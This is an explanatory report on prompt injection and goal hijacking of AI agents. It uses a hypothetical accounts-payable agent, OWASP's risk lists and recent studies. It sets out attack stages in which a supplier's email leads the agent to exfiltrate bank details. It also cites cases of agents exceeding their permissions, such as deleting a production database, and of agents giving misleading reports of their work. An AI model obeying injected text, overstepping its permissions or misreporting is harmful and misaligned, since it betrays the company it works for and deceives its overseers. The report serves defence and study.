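# Prompt injection and goal hijacking of AI agents in business workflows

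## What an AI agent is and why text can redirect it

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model. An attacker puts text where the model will read it, and the text makes the model act in ways the developer did not intend. With a plain chatbot, the result is usually an odd or embarrassing answer. An AI agent can send email, query company records or move money, so the same kind of text can redirect a whole task to serve the attacker. OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has separate entries for the two problems, Prompt Injection and Agent Goal Hijack.

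### The agent loop

"AI agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from an industry body of AI developers, provisionally defines an agent as software that uses outside tools to pursue a goal for its user. In practice, this means a language model that chooses and calls tools in a loop until the task is complete. The software around the model, which the brief calls the harness, runs the loop.

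A hypothetical company uses an agent to handle accounts payable, which means checking and paying suppliers' invoices. The agent reads supplier emails, looks up vendor records, schedules payments and sends replies. A clerk asks it to deal with the new invoices.

1. The harness assembles the text for the first step. It starts with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions ("pay only vendors on file", say), adds descriptions of the tools, and ends with the clerk's request. All the text the model reads at one step makes up the context window.
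2. The model produces output. Here the output is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in the details: fetch the latest message from the invoice mailbox.
3. Ordinary software carries out the call. The model only generates text and has no connection of its own to the mailbox or the bank.
4. The harness adds the tool result, in this case a supplier's email, to the context window and runs the model again.
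5. The model reads everything so far and produces the next tool call, perhaps a search for the vendor's record. The cycle repeats until the model writes a closing message to the clerk instead of a tool call.

At the fourth step, an outsider's email is added to the developer's rules and the clerk's request. The agent needs the email to pay the invoice, and if the supplier writes that the due date has moved, the agent should change the payment date to match. The email must therefore affect what the agent does without setting its task, and the developer needs the model to maintain that distinction at every step.

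### Instructions and data in one sequence

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. This sequence can include the system prompt, the user's request, an email and the model's own earlier output. Short markers called role tags separate these parts by labeling each stretch of text as coming from the system, the user, the model or a tool.

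These tags began as a formatting trick. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) recount how an early model, given a sum to solve, might continue with another sum instead of the answer. People learned to lay out their prompts like a script, with a line for the user and a line for the assistant, so that an answer became the likely continuation. Developers later replaced the script with formal tags that software inserts and users cannot type, and added more roles as engineering needs arose. The tags now also indicate priority. The model should follow the system prompt over the user, and should treat tool output as information rather than instructions.

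Nothing enforces that rank the way a processor can block an ordinary program from writing to protected memory. A role tag is a few more tokens in the sequence, and its effect depends entirely on what the model learned about such tokens in training. Keeping outsiders from inserting real tags is worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will treat the text between the tags as it should.

Ye and colleagues measured how strongly role tags affect a model's internal representation of text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which tag surrounded a given token. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then put the users' messages from 200 real conversations inside tool tags, where an injected command sits when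 an agent reads it. If the tags determined how the model represented the text, the classifier should have rated it as tool output. Across four models, it instead gave the text an average probability of 76–88% of being a user message and no more than 20% of being tool output.

Attacks succeeded more often when the classifier rated the injected request as more like user text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a secret file, the success rate was 2% in the group rated least like user text and 70% in the group rated most like it. System prompts have a related weakness. The further a token is from the start of the text, the less it registers as system text, and extra system tags make no difference. Ye and colleagues suggest this is why long system prompts lose their priority.

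The four models are moderately sized, at 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the method assumes that roles correspond to simple directions in a model's activations. The percentages may well differ in the largest commercial models. But the tags are a learned convention in any model that takes its input this way, whatever its size.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

In September 2022, Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, was told to translate a sentence into French but instead followed a contrary instruction inside the sentence. It did so even when he added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain such tricks. A day later, the software developer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" because the pattern reminded him of SQL injection, an older flaw.

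Programs query databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written program builds its query by pasting whatever a visitor typed, such as a user name, into a string of SQL. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can then get the database to run it, and so read or delete records. Parameterised queries prevent this. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder for the name and passes the name separately, so the database engine never interprets the name as a command, whatever characters it contains.

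Willison hoped for something similar for prompt injection, with one parameter for instructions and another for data, which the model would treat differently. A reader told him that one GPT-3 variant already accepted the two separately, but still followed instructions injected into the data field. Four days after coining the term, he wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but not how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought a parameterised prompt would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture of language models.

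Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has since published much the same view. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, its technical director for platforms research, David C, argued that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a similar fix. A database engine handles commands and stored values differently, and parameterised queries rely on that difference. A language model processes all its input the same way, to predict the next token. Researchers try to detect injected text, train models to prioritise instructions over data, and mark data as data. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it.

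This is a strong argument about how present models work, but it does not prove that the problem can never be solved. David C writes that injection "may never be totally mitigated", and Willison limited his doubt to the current architecture. Vendors have not claimed a solution. When OpenAI launched its browser agent, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem", as quoted in an October 2025 entry in Willison's series *Prompt injection* (2025).

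### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct injection, the person using the system types the injected text. Three days after Willison's post, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work. Users soon got it to recite its own instructions and promise to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. The attackers were the bot's own users, and what little harm they did fell on the startup.

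Perez and Ribeiro (2022) studied this situation two months later in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. They showed that simple handwritten inputs could misdirect GPT-3, and they named two kinds of attack, goal hijacking and prompt leaking. Prompt leaking meant getting the model to reveal its system prompt. Goal hijacking meant getting the model to print a phrase the attacker chose instead of doing its job, as *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes it. The term has since broadened to cover attacks on agents. An agent's goal governs a series of actions, so an attacker who changes the goal also changes which records the agent opens and whom it pays.

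*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect injection, in which an outsider places the injected text in something the system will later read, such as a web page, code repository or email. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user. In an indirect attack, the outsider needs no account and no access to the system, and the harm falls on an innocent user. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on test applications they had built. They foresaw an email assistant that reads a hostile message, gathers personal data and sends it away without anyone's involvement. They also observed that an attacker might only have to state an aim because the model could work out the steps itself, which means that a more capable agent can leave the attacker with less work.

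The boundary between direct and indirect injection is not always clear. Greshake and colleagues mention an exploit in which a user copies a passage from an attacker's website and pastes it into ChatGPT, unaware that it contains an added instruction. The user enters the text, but an outsider wrote it and the user is the victim. Knowing who wrote the text is therefore more useful for working out who is at risk than knowing how it reached the model.

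Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A jailbreaker is a user who wants the model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a drug. The target is the model's safety training, and the potential victims are the people the output might hurt. Willison (2024) objected to confusing the two. By his test, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if an application has combined a developer's trusted text with someone else's untrusted text. Ye and colleagues, however, count a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's message imitates a more privileged role, for example by posing as the system prompt.

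A model that refuses every dangerous request can still be vulnerable to indirect injection, because the injected request may not be dangerous in itself. "Pay this invoice to this account" is an ordinary request in an accounts office. Whether the agent should act on it depends on who wrote it, and refusal training aimed at harmful topics does not address that.

### The confused deputy

"Confused deputy" is an older security term for a program that an attacker tricks into doing something the program has permission to do but the attacker does not. For example, a supplier cannot schedule payments from a company's bank account, but the company's accounts-payable agent can. Because the agent reads the supplier's email, the supplier could try to trick it into scheduling a payment by putting instructions in a message.

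David C prefers the confused-deputy comparison to code injection, but programmers can fix a classical confused deputy, for instance by making it check on whose behalf each request is made. In his view a language model is "inherently confusable", so a company should plan for the confusion and limit the harm it can cause. He advises companies to assume, as the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call. If an organisation cannot accept the remaining risk, the task may be unsuitable for a language model.

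He also passes on a rule of thumb from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is appealingly simple, but it would stop the accounts-payable agent from paying invoices. After opening an invoice, the agent would have only the supplier's privileges. It could do no harm with those, but a supplier can only write to the company and wait to be paid, not make the payment itself.

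### What the accounts-payable agent can do, and who can write to it

The company wants the agent to finish its work without interruption, so it has given the agent broad permissions, and no person approves a payment before it goes out. The agent has four tools.

| Tool | Permission | Who can write the text it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Read mailbox | Every message and attachment in the shared invoice mailbox | Anyone who has the address |
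| Look up vendor | Read-only access to every vendor's contacts, bank details and payment history | Finance staff, and suppliers through the registration form that fills some fields |
| Schedule payment | Any amount and date, to any bank account | The payment software, which repeats the reference line from the invoice |
| Send reply | Any text to any address | The company's mail system, which returns a confirmation |

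The model also receives two inputs that don't pass through a tool: the system prompt and tool descriptions, which the company's developers write, and the requests, which finance clerks write. Any content that someone other than the developer or the user could have written is untrusted. This includes the mailbox and also the vendor database, which looks internal but contains text that a supplier typed. It also includes the reference line in a payment confirmation, which came from a supplier's invoice. The model's own earlier output stays in the context window too, and its summary of an email deserves no more trust than the email.

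The agent's permissions stay the same from one step to the next, so right after opening a message from an unknown sender, it can still look up another supplier's bank details, schedule a payment to a new account or write to any address.

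## How OWASP defines and ranks the two risks

Outsiders can write text that the accounts-payable agent reads, and the agent keeps broad permissions while reading it. OWASP divides such weaknesses, and the attacks that exploit them, among several entries on two lists. Companies cite these entries in security questionnaires, audits and test plans, so the boundaries between entries affect what a company tests for and counts.

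### Who makes the lists

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a foundation best known for its Top 10 list of web application risks. Its documents are free and have no legal force, but auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from Respan, a company that sells security tests for AI agents.

Prompt Injection is on OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, which first appeared in 2023. OWASP (2026) credits the current edition, dated 3 August 2026, to hundreds of AI security experts. Agent Goal Hijack is on a newer list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP released on 9 December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by the list's leaders Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, describes an early public draft, thousands of comments and a review board with members from the US standards agency NIST,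 the Alan Turing Institute and Microsoft's AI red team.

The lists therefore record what many professionals agree is important, and some of those professionals have products to sell. The agentic list's review board included the chief technology officer of Zenity, an agent security company, and OWASP (2026) welcomed four security vendors as sponsors in its press release promoting the new LLM list. This doesn't make the rankings wrong, but it is a reason to check them against something besides expert opinion.

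### Prompt injection in three editions

Prompt Injection has ranked first (LLM01) in all three editions of the LLM list, while its definition has widened. *OWASP Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications*, a guide to the 2023 edition by the security company CrowdStrike, describes the risk as crafted input that influences or overrides a model's intended behaviour. "Crafted" implies that someone wrote the input for that purpose.

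The 2025 edition, published in November 2024, has no such requirement. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* covers any prompt that changes a model's behaviour or output "in unintended ways", including text that people cannot see but the model processes. It includes direct and indirect injection, either of which can be accidental. In OWASP's example, a company puts an instruction in a job advertisement to identify AI-written applications. An applicant who is unaware of the instruction uses a language model to improve their résumé and triggers the detection.

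OWASP also treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, whereas Willison treats them as separate. OWASP's LLM01 category therefore covers both a user talking a chatbot out of its safety rules and an outsider hijacking a payment. OWASP advises developers to reduce prompt injection through safeguards in their own applications, but says that preventing jailbreaks requires continuing updates to the model's training.

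The 2025 definition speaks of "user prompts", which fits indirect injection poorly because the user's own prompt may be harmless. In 2026 OWASP defined the risk by its effect on the developer's intentions instead. As Respan summarises the new entry, the input can be a retrieved document, a tool result, an image, an audio track, the model's own intermediate reasoning or something stored in memory. The entry also names three features of a deployment that make an injection more serious:

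- The context window pools the system prompt with untrusted content.
- Memory can carry an injection into later sessions, so one successful attempt keeps affecting the system.
- An agent can turn a manipulated output into a real action, such as a payment.

The 2026 edition gives more prominence to cross-modal attacks, in which the instructions sit inside an image or a recording instead of text. Vendors' summaries also credit it with adding these attacks, but the 2025 edition already included a scenario with a prompt hidden in an image and warned that cross-modal attacks could be hard to detect. Invicti, which sells application security tools, lists audio and video among the possible carriers in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) and calls this route mostly undefended.

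### Agent Goal Hijack

OWASP defines Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) as an attacker changing an agent's objectives, task selection or decision-making. The attacker may do this through prompts, deceptive tool outputs, forged messages from other agents or poisoned data.

*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide presentation by the list's chair, illustrates the change with an email assistant. A user asks it to summarise a thread that contains an attacker's message. The assistant instead gathers earlier emails and attachments and sends them outside the company. Sotiropoulos bases the example on EchoLeak, a real flaw in Microsoft's Copilot. The user's request is legitimate and never changes, but the agent ends up working on a different task.

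One of his slides still uses an earlier name for the entry, "Agent Behavior Hijack". The final name is more informative, because almost every entry on the agentic list involves a change in an agent's behaviour, including attacks in which the agent keeps its assigned task but carries it out badly.

Under the 2026 definition, nearly every goal hijack that works through text is also a prompt injection, because an input has changed the model's behaviour against the developer's intentions. But a prompt injection can leave the agent's goal unchanged, as when a supplier's email makes the accounts-payable agent write its closing message in rhyme but the agent still pays the right invoice.

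### The model as component and as actor

With the 2026 edition, OWASP explicitly separated the scope of its two lists. The LLM list covers models used as components of an application, while the agentic list covers models that can act by calling tools, keep memory between sessions and affect other systems.

The accounts office could use a model as a component or as an actor. As a component, the model might summarize each invoice for a clerk, who would make the payment in separate software. An invoice containing injected instructions could make the summary wrong, which is an LLM01 problem, but this would cause a loss only if the clerk believed the summary. As an actor, the model schedules the payment itself, and the agentic list applies.

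The two lists overlap in practice. OWASP keeps Excessive Agency, the entry for systems that can do too much, on the component list as LLM03:2026, even though its typical cases involve tools and permissions. The 2026 prompt injection entry also discusses agents' actions. Respan reports that OWASP expects many real incidents to fall on the boundary between the lists and advises companies to read both. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a blog post from another security vendor, suggests sorting AI systems instead by whether they can call tools, whether they keep information between sessions, and what they can write to. These questions are easier to answer than whether a system is an "agent".

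### Four attacks on the accounts-payable agent

The four hypothetical attacks below all begin with a supplier's email. In the planted-note example, the company has also given the agent a store of notes that persists between sessions.

| Attack | What happens | Closest agentic entry |
|---|---|---|
| Redirected task | The agent drops the invoice, collects other suppliers' bank details and emails them to the attacker | Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) |
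| Wrong account | The agent pays the invoice, but to an account given in the email instead of the one on file | Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02) |
| Planted note | The agent saves a false account number in its notes, and weeks later uses it to pay a genuine invoice | Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06) |
| Runaway agent | After repeated injections, the agent makes unauthorised payments during unrelated tasks and reports them as routine | Rogue Agents (ASI10) |

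Prompt injection starts all four, so LLM01 applies to each of them. The agentic entries describe what happened next.

The wrong-account attack is also a goal hijack if the agent's goal was to pay that particular supplier, but if the goal was only to pay the invoice, the agent kept its goal and misused the payment tool. OWASP's definition of ASI01 is broad enough to cover this attack because it includes changes to how an agent makes decisions. As an example of Tool Misuse, Sotiropoulos describes an agent told to clear out old records. An attacker's input leads it to treat valid records as old, so it deletes them using permissions it legitimately holds. One workable test for telling the two risks apart is whether the clerk would still recognise the task the agent was attempting. A clerk would recognise a payment to the wrong account as a failed attempt at the assigned work, but would not recognise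 a bulk email of bank details as one.

Unlike the other attacks, the planted note takes effect some time after the hostile email arrives. When the money leaves, the context window may contain only a note that the agent wrote, so an investigator who looks at that day's messages would find nothing wrong. LLM01:2026 also covers persistence in memory, so the two lists overlap here. If the company required a clerk to approve the payment, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09) could also apply. Sotiropoulos describes nearly the same case, in which an assistant declares a supplier payment safe because a poisoned memory entry has affected its checks, and a finance employee approves the fraudulent payment.

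Rogue Agents is the hardest entry to separate from the rest. OWASP lists repeated injections among its causes, along with gradual drift in behaviour and compromised components. But reading an email does not alter a model's trained parameters, so if the agent continues to misbehave in later tasks, the effect probably persists through its notes or another stored input. Memory and Context Poisoning describes that cause better. Rogue Agents is most distinct when an agent departs from its assigned goal without an attacker's involvement. Sotiropoulos's example is a Replit coding agent that invented a maintenance task for itself, deleted a production database and then gave misleading reports about it.

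Unlike all of these, Excessive Agency exists before any attack. OWASP attributes it to excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy, and the accounts-payable agent has all three. It can email any address, though it only needs to answer suppliers, it can read every vendor's bank details, and no person approves its payments. If the payment tool accepted only the account on file, the email could still fool the model, but it could not send the payment to the wrong account.

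### How OWASP ranked the 2026 list

OWASP ranked earlier editions of the LLM list on practitioners' judgment alone. For the 2026 edition, it also used incident data. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the project had gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It then built classifiers, which could sort the 6,639 incidents that had enough detail. The remaining 1,075, about 14%, could not affect the ranking.

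The vote counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. The project's leaders did not want one noisy year of data to override the judgment of hundreds of practitioners, but they considered a quarter enough to move an entry by a tier when votes and incidents differed widely.

Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third, a move supported by both practitioner votes and incident data. The two rankings differed most on Misinformation, which means false or unsupported output that looks credible enough to act on. It was near the bottom in the votes and near the top in the incident data, and it moved from ninth to seventh. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners voted prompt injection first, but that it would have missed the top ten based on incidents alone.

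The three-to-one weighting does not fully explain why prompt injection ranked first. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the two ranks, prompt injection would have scored at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, because it fell outside the top ten by incidents. Sensitive Information Disclosure, on which votes and incidents closely agreed, would have scored 2 if it came second in both, and would have taken first place. OWASP must have combined something other than plain ranks, perhaps scores that reward a large lead in the vote, or else adjusted the result. According to Invicti, prompt injection stayed first mainly because of OWASP's explanation for its low incident count.

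### Why the incident count might be low

OWASP attributes the low count to what it calls a defence effect. It argues that security teams work hard against injection, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database" and the count understates the risk. This reasoning is sound to the extent that better defences reduce the number of successful attacks even if attackers try as often as before. But the count excludes attacks that defences stopped, so the low number is not itself evidence that the defences worked.

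The explanation is also hard to reconcile with OWASP's advice to assume that the model will be fooled. Wilson told ReversingLabs that injection techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. Both claims could be true if the successful defences are limits on what a fooled model can do. But such limits should also reduce Excessive Agency incidents, and the incident data supported moving that entry up. Perhaps careful companies stop most attacks and careless ones account for most of the incidents, but then the careless ones should be reporting injections too.

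If OWASP is right about the effect of defences, weakly defended agents should suffer far more successful injections than well-defended ones that face similar attempts. To test this, researchers would need to know how many agents were in use, how strongly each was defended, and how many attacks each faced. OWASP has data closer to this for web applications, where its 2025 list draws on data covering more than 2.8 million applications. Its incident data for language models doesn't count the systems in which nothing went wrong.

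The risk may also be smaller than practitioners believe. Advait Patel, a security engineer who leads another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what worries practitioners, while the incidents show what has caused harm. Mend.io argues that security professionals are attuned to risks that involve an attacker, which would lead them to overrate injection and underrate ordinary model errors. Criminals may have easier ways to steal money from an accounts office than planting instructions for its AI agent. If so, company logs would show few serious attempts, and even companies with poorly defended agents would rarely suffer losses.

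A low incident count would still not prove the voters wrong. The count gives a harmless wrong answer and a stolen customer database the same weight, and it covers a past period when fewer agents could move money. Practitioners may have based their votes on the damage they expect. Figures for the loss per incident would help distinguish a rare but costly risk from a small one.

Under-reporting could produce the same low count. Vulnerability databases mainly record flaws that researchers find in products and disclose. A company whose in-house agent pays a fraudster has no product flaw to publish and good reasons to keep quiet. It may not know about the injection, because a diverted payment looks like ordinary invoice fraud unless someone examines what the agent read. False output is easier to notice, since a user can often check the answer. Investigators could measure the gap by examining a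 random sample of agents' logs for unnoticed injections and comparing public records with those held confidentially by insurers and incident-response firms.

The remaining possibility is that the incidents are in the data under other names. Prompt injection is a cause, while several other entries describe results. An injected email that makes an agent reveal bank details also counts as Sensitive Information Disclosure. If the agent had more access than it needed, the incident also counts as Excessive Agency, which applies regardless of why the model misbehaved. Reports often describe the damage in more detail than the text that caused it. If the classifiers gave each incident only one label, they could have counted many injections under the two categories ranked just below LLM01.

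OWASP has given a single incident several labels elsewhere. Claw Times' *OWASP GenAI Exploit Roundup Q1 2026 Agent Security Taxonomy* describes an OWASP review that matched eight incidents to entries on both lists. One was a breach of Mexican government agencies by attackers who used Anthropic's Claude, and its labels included Excessive Agency, Sensitive Information Disclosure and Tool Misuse. If the classifiers for the 2026 ranking also allowed several labels per incident, misfiling would explain less of the gap, although they would still miss any injection that a report didn't mention.

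Misfiling is the easiest of these explanations to test because the records already exist. Reviewers could take a random sample, record each incident's cause and consequence separately, and recount. They could start with *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset posted by a user called emmanuelgjr. It has 7,725 entries, close to OWASP's total, though nothing shows that the two collections are the same. It labels entries by OWASP category and marks whether each has been curated, reviewed or only processed automatically. It also includes both research demonstrations and real attacks, which reviewers would have to separate before counting. If the recount moved prompt injection into the top ten, OWASP would have a much smaller gap to attribute to strong defences.

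## How injected content reaches an agent and changes what it does

In the redirected-task attack, a supplier's email leads the accounts-payable agent to collect other suppliers' bank details and send them to the attacker. The attack has several stages, and most depend on something the attacker doesn't fully control.

### One attack, stage by stage

1. The attacker writes to a source the agent reads. Here that is the invoice mailbox, whose address the company gives to suppliers. The message has to get past the spam filter, and the attacker needs a rough idea of what the agent can do. That is easy to guess, since an agent that pays invoices probably has access to vendor records.
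2. The agent retrieves the message. The clerk asks it to deal with the new invoices, so it fetches recent mail, and the attacker's email has to be included. If the harness fetched mail only from vendors on file, the attacker would first need to take over a supplier's email account.
3. The model reads the text as relevant to its task. The email contains an invoice and a request about other suppliers' accounts. The model has to connect the request with its work and treat it as coming from someone entitled to make it.
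4. The plan changes. A simple agent has no plan beyond the text in its context window and the next tool call, so the change happens when the model looks up another vendor instead of scheduling the payment. Collecting many suppliers' details takes many calls. The model could go back to the invoice at any of them, but its own earlier output now shows it partway through the attacker's task.
5. A tool call carries out the change. The model produces a call to email the bank details to an outside address. The software sends the email only if the tool accepts that address and no rule or person blocks the call. This agent can write to anyone without approval, so the details leave the company.
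6. The agent reports normal completion. It pays the invoice and tells the clerk that the new invoices are done. The attacker already has the details, so the report affects only how soon someone discovers the theft. As Lee, Kim and Lee found in *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026), an agent's closing message mentions some successful injections and omits others.

Stopping the attack at any of the first five stages protects the bank details, although the agent may already have sent some if it sends them in batches. Many experiments begin at the third stage, with the hostile text already in front of the model. Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) point out in *Hidden in the Comments*, a study of instructions planted in program code, that their success rates therefore don't give the probability of an attack working from start to finish. The chance that one hostile email succeeds against a company could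 be much lower than a laboratory figure, but an attacker can send many emails.

### Entry routes

Besides email, attackers can plant content in web pages, documents and database records, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). The table includes routes that the accounts-payable agent would gain if the company connected it to more systems. Some use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data.

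| Route | Who can write to it | When the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Email and calendar | Anyone with the address, including people who send meeting invitations | When it checks the mailbox or schedule |
| Shared documents and retrieval stores | Anyone with editing rights, and the authors of outside files that staff upload | When it opens the document or a search returns a passage |
| Support tickets and web forms | Customers, suppliers and sometimes anonymous visitors | When it handles the ticket or looks up the record that the form created |
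| Web pages | The site's owner, and visitors who can post comments or reviews | When it visits the page |
| Images | Whoever supplies the scan, photograph or logo | When the model views the image or software extracts its text |
| Tool descriptions over MCP | The operator of the tool server | When the harness loads the list of tools |
| Tool results over MCP | The operator, and anyone who can write to the data behind the tool | After it calls the tool |
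| Stored memory | The agent, using content from any other route | When the software recalls the note |
| Messages from other agents | The other agent, and indirectly the authors of whatever that agent read | When the message arrives |

An attacker can usually count on an agent reading an email, but can be less sure that it will read a passage planted in a retrieval store. The software typically cuts documents into passages and returns those that best match the agent's query, so the attacker's passage must resemble something the agent is likely to search for. The advantage for the attacker is that the passage may remain in the store for months.

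A tool description can affect the agent even if the agent never calls the tool, because the model reads the descriptions at every step. A company that checks a server's descriptions only when connecting it won't notice if the operator later changes them.

An agent's memory and the messages it gets from other agents can hide where text came from. Suppose one agent summarises supplier emails and another makes payments. An attacker's request in one of those emails can reach the payment agent through the summary, which looks like internal work, even though the payment agent never opens the email.

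Permission to supply content to an agent does not include permission to direct it, whichever route the content takes. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes this mismatch of authority for web pages, tools and memory.

### Why models comply

Training language models to follow instructions is an obvious possible cause of their vulnerability to prompt injection. If it were the main cause, base models, which have learned only to continue text, should be much less vulnerable. Munir and colleagues compared four base models with six instruction-trained models, all built for writing code and with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They put an instruction to write insecure code in a comment, a note programmers leave in a program, and had each model complete the program.

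On average, 86.5% of the base models' completions contained a security weakness of at least medium severity, compared with 84.5% for the instruction-trained models. On ordinary coding tasks without such comments, the rate ranged from 1.7% to 5.1% across models. In three pairs that allowed a closer comparison, instruction training never made a model more susceptible.

A base model may comply because code usually does what the comment above it describes, which makes insecure code the likely continuation. Emails are less regularly followed by someone doing what they ask, so the result may not fully apply to an accounts office. The ordinary tasks also used different programs from the attack tasks, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the comment alone. But because the rates were nearly equal, developers probably couldn't solve the problem just by giving models less instruction training.

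More capable models are not reliably safer. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) tested models that generate training data by answering questions about passages of text. Some passages contained an instruction that conflicted with the requested task. Compliance with one such instruction rose from 26% in a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to 74% at 4 billion and 95% at 32 billion. The smallest model stayed on task mainly because it couldn't carry out the competing instruction. Munir and colleagues found no clear relation with size among their ten models, perhaps because even the smallest could write the insecure code.

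Developers also train models to rank instructions by role, but *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that six models applied the ranking inconsistently, even in simple conflicts between formatting instructions.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave eight models 41 pairs of incompatible requirements, such as answering in a structured data format or in plain prose. Every model met the requirements over 94% of the time when there was no conflict. When the system prompt contained one requirement and the user's message the other, the share of responses that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96%. Compared with a control in which both requirements were in the user's message, three models gave a requirement more weight when it came from the system prompt, three gave it less, and two treated it about the same. The experiment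 did not include tool output, so it doesn't show how often these models would obey instructions in a supplier's email.

A model may follow an injected instruction because it mistakes who wrote it, or it may recognise the source and comply anyway. Ye and colleagues argue that mistaking the source is the main problem. In their tests with the secret file, they changed only the framing around the injected command, so differences in the command cannot explain why attacks succeeded more often when the model mistook it for user text. They concluded that models identify who is speaking from style, wording and even plain statements about the source. On this view, models that resist familiar attacks have largely memorised what those attacks look like, whereas a model that correctly recognised an email as tool output would ignore an injected command however it was worded.

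Balp-Straffon and colleagues examined the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, the model that followed the system prompt least often. A classifier could use the activations just before the answer began to predict, with 97% accuracy averaged over the two outcomes, whether the model would follow the system prompt or the user. A classifier that used only surface features, such as the type of conflict, reached 80%. Adjusting the activations raised the rate at which the model followed the system prompt from 13% to 53% on four of the conflicts. Llama-3.1-8B therefore carries a usable signal about which instruction it will follow, even though it usually sides with the user.

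This is compatible with the model misidentifying who wrote each instruction, because a signal that predicts which instruction it will follow need not track authorship. More training on the ranking could help if the model correctly identifies the supplier's text but follows it anyway. If it mistakes the supplier's text for the clerk's, it would do what the supplier asks even if it followed the ranking perfectly.

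### Text that imitates authority or the user's task

Some claims of authority affect a model more than others. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), explicitly stating whose judgment took precedence made a large difference to how much models deferred, while describing a partner's credentials made only a small difference that could have been chance. The experiment did not involve attacks, but it suggests that a job title in an email signature may influence a model less than an explicit rule about who decides.

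Agents should consider some claims of authority. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The claim of approval is relevant information, because whether the agent should pay depends on whether the claim is true. An agent that ignored all such claims would also ignore genuine approvals.

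Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested the effect of these claims with 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause. One email in each pair claimed authority, for example by citing a policy that allowed the assistant to reply, and the other did not. The user asked only for read-only work, such as a summary, while the system prompt let the assistant act when appropriate. An assistant using Llama-3.3-70B sent a reply to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the others. The claims therefore added little, since the assistant exceeded the user's request about half the time without them. Against a stronger model, an automated attacker that revised its emails after each failure succeeded far more often than these crude claims did.

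An agent can also act on an unauthorised request because it arrives with a legitimate one. In 100 further scenarios, a colleague's email asked the assistant to do one task its user had authorised, such as updating a tracker, and one the user had not authorised, which was to write to someone outside the organisation. Nobody was trying to deceive the assistant. GPT-5.2 still sent the outside message in 65% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12% and the others' to zero. A supplier who adds an unrelated request to a real invoice creates much the same situation for the accounts-payable agent.

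Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking legitimate requests. For example, an email may state that the finance director has approved a supplier's new bank account. The director may really have approved it, or an attacker may have invented the approval. An agent that cannot check has the same information in both cases, so its probability of paying, *p*, is the same. It pays the attacker with probability *p* when the approval is false, and wrongly refuses the supplier with probability 1 − *p* when it is true. Any change to *p* that makes one error less likely makes the other more likely by the same amount.

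The argument holds only when the two cases look identical to the agent. A company could tell them apart by keeping approvals in a record that only the director can change, or by phoning the supplier on a known number. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof doesn't show that indistinguishable cases will always exist, though they expect more of them as agents become more autonomous. Companies already have ways to verify bank details, but an agent would find it harder to check an email claiming that an important client will leave unless someone confirms a meeting today.

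### How far the agent departs from its task

The smallest change is one added action. The agent processes the invoices as the clerk asked, but also sends an email to the attacker. The clerk receives the expected work, and the only sign of the attack may be one logged tool call that the task did not require.

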